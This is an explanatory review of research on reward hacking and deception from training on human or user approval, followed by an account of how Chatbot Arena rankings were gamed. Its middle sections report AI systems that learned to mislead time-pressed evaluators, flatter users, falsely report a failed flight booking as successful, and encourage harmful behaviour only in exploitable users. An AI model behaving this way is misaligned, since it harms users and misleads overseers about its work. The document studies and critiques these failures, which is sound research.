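When training on people's approval fails, the system may drift towards answers that people dislike, which a new round of verdicts reveals. It may instead get better at producing wrong answers that people accept. New verdicts don't reveal that failure, because they make the system look improved.

### Summaries that people stopped liking

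*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a visible failure measured with real people. The OpenAI team paid labellers to compare summaries of posts from Reddit, a discussion site, and used the roughly 65,000 comparisons for RLHF. The method worked. Labellers preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

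To see what too much tuning would do, the researchers then trained a series of systems against an early version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the original system. Labellers compared each system's summaries with the human-written ones. Light tuning improved the summaries. With heavier tuning, the reward model predicted further gains, but the labellers liked the results less, and eventually its predictions tended to be the opposite of their choices. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall with a simulated judge.

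Labellers could catch this failure because the reward model had faults they did not share. For example, it was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit both improved and shortened a summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested this way scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

The experiment also showed that a measure can stop matching human judgement on a tuned system even if the system wasn't tuned to that measure. ROUGE, an older automatic score, counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. It matched labellers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the untuned system. For summaries from the system tuned to the reward model, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

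The labellers had an easy task, since they were checking summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (a few dozen words) against short posts. They also had a lot of training. In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, labellers had favoured summaries copied from the source text and often disagreed with the researchers. Those labellers rated the resulting system well, but the researchers thought its summaries were fairly poor. This time, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. The labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

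### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training can produce failures that human evaluators don't notice. They distinguish an oracle reward, which reflects underlying quality; a human reward, which is the verdict of a person with limited time; and a training reward, which is a cheap automatic substitute for that verdict.

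If the training reward reflects weaknesses in people's judgment, a system that exploits those weaknesses may also persuade real people more often without being right more often. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended".

To measure this, the researchers needed tasks with known answers. One was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Several people with no time limit had settled the correct answers. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the system had to pick one and argue for it. The other task was APPS, a set of programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

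The researchers trained the question-answering system in two separate runs, one with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments for this task, and the other with a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, there were too few stored verdicts to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues first watched how people review programs. The reviewers mostly wrote a few simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in APPS. This crude check correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one reviewer and another. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

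Human evaluators made the final judgments. To judge answers to the questions, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a practice round. Those dropped included people who simply agreed with whatever the system argued. To judge the programs, the researchers kept 10 of 20 students, all with experience in Python. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the system before or after training. The study used 250 questions for each task.

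| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

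Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up with an error rate of 58.5% on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that the system got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be explained by a change in which questions it failed.

A few gullible evaluators cannot explain the rise in errors, because error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first case, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, which tested programming. The programming result is the least certain statistically, with only ten reviewers and a p-value of 0.049. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain it, because reviewers spent slightly longer on the tuned system's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

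Judging by the evaluators' comments, the system's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence before training. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator cited statistics the system had made up about the economics of academic publishing as a reason for agreeing with it. The programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so reviewers relied more on their own simple tests. One faulty program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but it passed all four of a reviewer's tests, and the reviewer was certain it was correct.

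As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained systems on true correctness and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. These systems became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and people mistook wrong outputs for correct ones much less often. On the question-answering task, the systems' arguments were generally unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure. Reinforcement learning alone therefore does not explain the effect, which probably comes from the flawed training reward.

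### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this study but instead wrote a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), which appeared in the blog-post track of ICLR, a machine learning conference. When they reran the published code for the question-answering task with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the reward rose during training and accuracy slipped, as in the original. But the trained system gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

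They found the likely reason in the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When they asked GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it judged that about 86% to 88% of examples lacked enough information to choose the right answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the system's argument, without any of the story.

The system therefore usually could not determine the answer, and the reward model could not check it. Training could do little to improve the system's accuracy, but it could make its arguments sound better.

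Chandna and colleagues then fixed one of the three set-ups, the question-answering task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They switched to a newer language model that could process a whole story, gave the story to both the system and the reward model, and had the system reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed close to 50%.

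The repair changed several things at once, so the researchers also ran the new set-up with the old faults put back. Accuracy stayed near chance, which shows that the model needed the full story to learn to answer correctly. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. In their summary, the researchers attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, but this result suggests that the newer model or the reasoning step also mattered.

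The critique has larger gaps too. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and the team could not afford to test the other question-answering set-up. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the repaired system's remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. For programming, they found that the code cut off about 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit might encourage dense, unreadable programs, but they did not retrain the system without the limit.

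Jiaxin Wen, the study's first author, replied that the researchers had deliberately withheld the full text from the reward model. He argued that people with little time cannot check a long article, and that judges in earlier research had also worked without the full text. He added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may well do the same. He still maintains that the deception was unintended, though he accepts that intention is a matter of degree.

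The reply is only partly convincing. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier research had other ways to check an argument. Wen's evaluators also had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, which do not include the passage, but the paper never discusses the omission or mentions the shortened stories. The control gives the original study some support. If it used the same shortened stories, the system still became more accurate when the reward favoured accuracy.

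### What is left of the result

The critique does not affect the measurements of people. Evaluators who took no part in the training, and who could read the passage or run the program, approved many more wrong outputs after training than before. A developer who relied on their verdicts would have reported an improvement of 6 to 14 points that did not exist. New verdicts are therefore not enough to confirm a gain when validators have little time and the task is hard.

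The programming result is also fairly reliable. The system received about two-thirds of the problems in full, so it could have learned to solve them. Its reward was based on about as much checking as a hurried reviewer does, and it became better at getting its work approved by such reviewers. However, the group of reviewers was small, and the length limit may have affected the result.

The claim that standard training makes wrong answers more convincing no longer holds. When the story was available, the question-answering system improved by becoming more accurate, even though its reward model was trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena votes.

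In the original study, about 48 of every 100 answers were wrong before training, and evaluators approved about 47% of those, or about 22. The repaired system gave 28 wrong answers in 100. Even if people approved 70% of them, the highest rate in the study, they would accept only about 20. By this rough calculation, users would accept slightly fewer errors overall, but validators would catch a much smaller share of the errors.

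### How OpenAI came to release a flatterer

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They write that this has already happened in real products, though the approval there came from users rather than paid annotators. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the ChatGPT update. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then compared these in A/B tests, which gave different versions to different users. A version known internally as HH did best, as users preferred its replies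 and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI had already used thumbs ratings to train the update, and now users' approval also helped it choose which version to release.

OpenAI had used user ratings before, and it considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. According to the company, the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

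The company's standing tests covered mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness. None of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy, though its published guidelines for the model discourage it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The expert testers who had doubts about the update belonged to the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone and tests new versions by talking to them. They found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too extravagant in its praise. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April.

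Users complained at once. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. But the complaints came from the most vocal users, and the users in the trial had liked HH, so the withdrawal doesn't show that most people had come to dislike it.

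*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A compliment may earn a thumbs-up at first but become tiresome or harmful over several weeks. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last two updates had been too flattering, but the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating and, according to outside psychiatrists, better at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with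 users, and he linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

No experiment isolates the effect of the thumbs data in this case, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams blamed the problem on giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked.

### What a heart emoji taught Meta's chatbot

A large experiment at Meta gives cleaner evidence, because the researchers changed only how much weight training gave to users' approval. Users of the company's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They first checked it on ten versions of the chatbot not tuned for hearts, where its scores correlated at 0.95 with the real changes in heart reactions.

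They then trained three versions of the chatbot, changing only the weight given to predicted hearts and leaving the weights for the helpfulness and safety rewards the same. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
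| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been about twice as likely as others to receive one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The most heavily tuned version sometimes did so turn after turn when a user's message was unclear. The tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and became more cheerful. Manheim and Garrabrant would call the goodbyes an example of causal Goodhart, because saying goodbye tends to accompany a satisfying conversation but does little to make the conversation satisfying.

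The gain in approval was small in absolute terms and came with a much larger change in the system's replies. Per million replies, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280, while replies containing "bye" rose from about 7,200 to 28,000.

In the summarisation experiment, heavy tuning eventually lowered people's actual approval. At Meta, actual approval kept rising along with predicted approval, so collecting more hearts from new users could not have exposed the problem. The researchers found the goodbyes by reading the replies and counting words.

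Han and colleagues did not measure whether the replies were correct. Their helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' verdicts, and it may have fallen partly because training the model to earn hearts as well left less room to improve helpfulness. They regard the lighter setting as a reasonable compromise. Hearts also have some link to lasting satisfaction, since users who gave them more often on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active a week or two later.

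### When only a few users can be fooled

Users usually give a heart or a thumbs-up before they know how things turned out. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what a system might learn from such feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

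In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they reacted badly when the assistant reported it. After a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings, but it began to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

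In another scenario, users discussed personal problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2% of these users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. The assistant learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

This is easy to miss in an average over many verdicts. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the models that had learned to target the 2% scored the same as before training. Adding standard safety examples to the training data improved models' scores on these benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. To detect it, a benchmark would need to include conversations with the kind of user the models had learned to exploit.

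Paid annotators are probably harder to exploit individually than users, who reveal a great deal during a conversation. A system usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

The simulation shows what could happen if some users reward harmful replies, but it doesn't estimate how many real users do. Williams and colleagues did not test real people because of cost and ethical problems, and cited Wen's experiment as supporting evidence from human subjects. That support is now weaker, partly because of the critique of Wen's experiment. Micah Carroll co-wrote both that critique and the simulation study.

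Asking for feedback later may help. *RLHS* (2025) reports a marketplace experiment in which users' immediate satisfaction rose steadily during standard training while the real benefit to them fell sharply. When the feedback instead took account of simulated consequences, the real benefit increased throughout training.

### Persuasive answers and false claims

The largest experiment with human subjects, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), studied persuasion directly. It had 76,977 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom. Most of them talked with a language model that tried to change their view on one of 707 political issues, and they rated their agreement before and after. Their position was similar to that of a validator reading an argument for an answer, although they were not judging whether the model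 was right.

The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, a system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open models, this selection increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The drop in accuracy was small, but the system was only lightly tuned. A language model with web search rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

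Accuracy fell much more between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. The March 2025 version shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The March version is probably the one OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained it, so they can't confidently attribute the drop in accuracy to user approval.

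Training models to be more persuasive did not always make their claims less accurate. When the researchers trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasiveness hardly changed.

In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. The number of these claims, whether true or false, was the best predictor of a change in opinion. The most persuasive systems became less accurate as they made more claims, but the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. One model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

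When instructed to argue with facts and evidence, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. A validator checking the fact-based arguments therefore has more claims to check, and a larger share of them are wrong. Each conversation contains at least nine inaccurate claims, compared with about two under other instructions.

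## Rankings by live votes: the Chatbot Arena case

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. It has no fixed questions and no answer key. The site began in 2023 as an academic project, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) reports more than 3 million votes on over 400 models by May 2025. Companies quote their Arena scores when they launch models, which gives them a strong reason to tune for these voters.

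### From votes to scores

Counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks athletes and video-game players. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ, and the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena then reports them on a scale like the one used for chess ratings:

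score = 400 × log₁₀ π + a constant

On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes against its rival, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, B wins 60% against C, and D wins 65% against C. Each of these pairs gets the same number of votes, and no other pairs meet. If C has a strength of 1 and a score of 1000, the results are:

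| Model | Share of votes won | Strength | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2.25 | 1141 |
| D | 65% | 1.86 | 1108 |
| B | 50% | 1.50 | 1070 |
| C | 37.5% | 1.00 | 1000 |

D won the largest share of its votes, but it faced only C, the weakest model. A ranks first because it did well against a better opponent. Voters never compared A and C directly, but the formula predicts that A would win 69% of votes between them. That prediction is sound only if voters judged all the pairs on similar tasks.

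### Why new votes help, and what they leave in place

Developers can't use repeated scores to overfit to Arena as easily as to a fixed test, because each month's votes come from new prompts and often from new people. If a model's score was too high by chance, later votes bring it back down.

Collecting more votes does not correct a preference that most voters share, such as one for long or confident replies, so a model tuned to write that way keeps its advantage. Voters do not have to check the facts first, and Arena has no answer key to compare their votes with.

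Some of the prompts are also repeats. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 197,217 conversations that Arena had sent to models from Cohere, an AI company, between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing exact and near duplicates eliminated an average of about 20% of each month's prompts. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a developer with one month's prompts can prepare for some of the next month's. Arena filters votes to limit how much the most common prompts count. After Arena strengthened this filter in July 2025, it removed around 10% of all votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

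### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone can download. In its announcement, Meta highlighted a score of 1417 on Arena, which ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that the public could not download. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta described this version in fine print as "optimized for conversationality".

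Arena responded by publishing the prompts, replies and votes from more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) notes that the experimental version's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', and often contained emoticons. Arena also tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

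Arena said publicly that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences, and promised to tighten its own policies. The Verge found that Meta had not broken any explicit rule. A Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", and its head of generative AI denied rumours that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets.

Voters really did prefer the experimental version's replies, so more votes would have confirmed its high rank. The problem emerged when researchers read the fine print and testers noticed that Maverick behaved differently on other platforms. Simon Willison, an independent researcher who had been impressed by the ranking, told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

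The fall from second to 32nd place may exaggerate how weak the released version was. Scores on the leaderboard were close together, so a small difference could lower a model's rank by many places, and some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from many benchmarks, lists the released model as 15th of 101 at the time on its page *Llama 4 Maverick*. The two lists cover different models, so their ranks are not directly comparable.

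Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He may not have seen this himself, since he has also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. But his account fits what Meta had already disclosed about Arena in its fine print.

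### Twenty-seven private versions

Companies can privately test unreleased models on Arena under made-up names. Arena tells the company how each one scored, and the company can release whichever it likes without publishing the other scores. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles and used the models' answers about their own identity to work out who had made the private ones. They found 27 from Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, along with 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

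Most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals.

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed privilege for a few companies. Arena did not dispute the figure of 27, but replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the system could handle. It added that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, including those that interpret images, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. So private testing was not secret, and Cohere had access. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that every company could test several versions, which suggests that the rules had not made this clear.

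Votes on a private version are new, but once a company has used them to choose which version to release, they are no longer an independent test of that version. The released version's score then tends to overstate its quality, because a version can be chosen partly for a lucky score, an effect known as the winner's curse. The two sides disagree about how large the effect is.

### How much the best version gains

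The researchers' estimate of the gain changed between versions of their paper. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, criticises an early draft in which testing 20 model versions raised the best score by 100 points. According to the note, the researchers had drawn scores from a normal distribution whose spread they chose, and that choice determined the result. In a later version of the paper, they simulated battles and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to them. They report a gain of about 50 points for 20 model versions in the main text of that paper, but still report about 100 points for only 10 in its summary of findings.

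Arena ran its own simulation with identical models, starting from real data. After 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, the best score was about 11 points too high. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance error has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such errors averages about 14. An 11-point advantage raises a model's chance of winning a vote from 50% to only 51.6%, and the advantage shrinks as new votes come in.

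The simulations differ mainly in whether the versions vary in strength. For the best of 20 versions to gain 50 points, their scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance error would produce. Most of the gain in Singh and colleagues' simulation therefore comes from real differences in how much voters like each version. Arena argues that selecting for such differences is desirable because one purpose of a benchmark is to help companies find their best model.

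That argument works only if the version voters like best is also the best model. Versions may differ partly in tone or layout, and selecting on votes then favours the one that best suits the voters' biases. Arena is right that chance adds little to a score, but its simulation used identical models, so it cannot show how much a company gains by choosing among versions with different styles. The two versions of Maverick suggest that the gain can be large.

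Private testing can also put models from different companies in the wrong order. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a company with weaker models on average tested several and released the best. That model ranked above the only one submitted by a company with stronger models.

### Two experiments on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, without telling Arena the two were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They took this as evidence that a company can rise in the ranking just by submitting a model more than once.

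Arena replied that the scores had overlapping confidence intervals, which the researchers had left out. A later version of the paper includes them, at roughly 20 points either way for each score. With that much uncertainty, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so Arena is right that a gap of 17 is not meaningful. But a reader who looks only at the ranks would see two copies of one model several places apart, and a company could publish the better rank.

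The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The intervals again overlap slightly, but the gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. This is only one pair, though, and it does not show whether the higher-scoring version was more useful or only more appealing to voters.

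### Training on Arena's prompts

A company whose models appear in more battles sees more of the prompts that voters write. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. On their busiest days, a single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

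The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data went to open models. The researchers put the share for fully open-source models at just under 9%, while Arena put the share for open models at 40.9%. Most of the gap arises because Arena also counted open-weight models, which people can download although the developer has not published everything needed to rebuild them. The researchers list these separately at 29.7%, which brings their total to 38.6%.

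To test how much such data could help, they trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of training examples from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each reply with one from Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

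| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model improved on Arena but not in general.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an automated judge and no human votes, so a gain on it is not a gain on Arena. The researchers had chosen it because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But a measure that ranks ordinary models correctly can fail on models that developers have tuned in a new way, as ROUGE did in OpenAI's summarisation experiment. *Style Outweighs Substance* gives another reason to doubt the automated judge, as it found that language-model judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of quality. Arena is right that the experiment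 does not show a 112% improvement in Arena rankings. That figure circulated widely because the paper's abstract reports it as a relative gain on ArenaHard.

The MMLU scores are also weak evidence of overfitting, because training on open-ended requests could make a model more useful in conversation without improving its answers to multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. To settle this, the researchers would need to check whether the replies to Arena-style prompts had become more accurate or only more appealing. Their experiment still shows that Arena data helps a model do well on Arena-style prompts, so unequal access to that data could give some companies an advantage.

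### Models that stop competing

Arena cannot keep every old model in its battles. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to be dropped in this way than proprietary ones.

A retired model keeps its old results while voters' requests change. Prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% of all prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was retired early would get little credit for it. A retired model's results can also affect other models' scores, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses them to compare models that may never have been paired directly.

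The researchers simulated an extreme case with four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on one task but only 20% of the time on the other. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on the first task, and the next 1,000 included more of the second. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the other three. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much retirement has distorted Arena's. Arena accepted the complaint about transparency and agreed to publish a list of retired models.

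### Controlling for style

Arena had begun to correct for one source of shared bias before the Maverick episode. In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: a reply's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. With s for a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, the formula becomes

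P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

σ is again the S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability. Each z is the difference between the two replies in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The regression estimates these effects together with the models' strengths. It can separate them because the same two models meet many times, and the longer reply doesn't always come from the same model.

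Suppose A and B are equally strong, but A's replies are always twice as long as B's. The difference in length divided by the combined length, z, is then 1/3. If γ, the weight on z, is 0.6 (a made-up value), length adds 0.2 to A's log-odds of winning, and A wins 55% of the votes. Without style control, A would score about 35 points above B. With style control, they get the same score, provided γ can be estimated from battles between other models.

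The correction changed the ranking noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, smaller models that had ranked surprisingly high, moved down, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model moved up. By October 2026, visitors saw the style-controlled ranking by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

Style control corrected the experimental Maverick's score much less, moving it only from second place to fifth. The released version then ranked far lower. The tuning may have improved some replies, but it probably also changed qualities that voters like and the formula did not measure, such as enthusiasm. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* therefore expanded the formula to include the number of emojis and a five-level rating of how positive each reply sounds.

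Correcting for more features does not solve the problem that a model may write more because it has more to say. Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that positive sentiment may go along with better answers. The formula also cannot detect false statements that voters missed. And a company that knows which features Arena corrects for can tune its models for other features.

The right correction also depends on the task. Arena removed style control as the default for its ranking of web-search assistants in August 2025, after finding that style affects votes differently there. In May 2026 it corrected for two more biases in battles that begin partway through an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the model on the left, and also the model from the same company as the one they had been talking to. These biases are easier to treat as mistakes than a preference for headings, because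 a reply's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality.

### The rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues ended their paper with five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, follows some of them:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Private scores go only to the company, which can withdraw an unreleased model |
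| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Companies can test several versions, with no stated number |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has made a swap like Maverick's harder. A company that wants a score for a model just before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. Arena has also dropped a sentence from its April 2026 policy that let companies choose standing instructions for a public model under test.

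Arena's rule on fresh votes now covers more models but is less precise. In May 2025, a score was provisional only if the company had tested more than 10 versions at the same time, and it stayed provisional until the model received 2,000 votes after release. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has "enough" new votes. The policy does not specify whether the earlier votes still count after that. If they do, new votes reduce the winner's curse but do not remove it.

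The larger problem is that a company can still test many versions privately and release the one voters like best. Because a private test can end after about 1,000 votes, chance affects scores more than in Arena's simulation. By the same rough calculation as before, the best of 50 identical models would score about 25 points too high. Arena also has a financial interest in private testing. It sells evaluations to AI companies, including tests of unreleased models, according to the investment research firm Sacra.

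### Expert questions and correct answers

In November 2025 Arena introduced a ranking based on expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. It also added eight rankings for fields such as medicine, law and mathematics. Arena reports that expert prompts separate models more sharply. The voters on these prompts may also be more likely to know the subject, since the person who writes a prompt usually judges the replies. But Arena selects the prompts by their depth and specificity and does not check voters' qualifications, so a vote could come from a patient who can ask a detailed medical question but can't tell which answer is right.

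In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested how well people judge correctness in comparisons like Arena's. They created deliberately flawed answers and had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The researchers made the answers for the experiment, so the results do not show how often Arena's voters choose a wrong answer over a right one.

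Arena has started to use evidence other than votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks using signals such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask the model to try again. A friendly tone probably influences downloads less than votes, although people can still download a file that contains mistakes.

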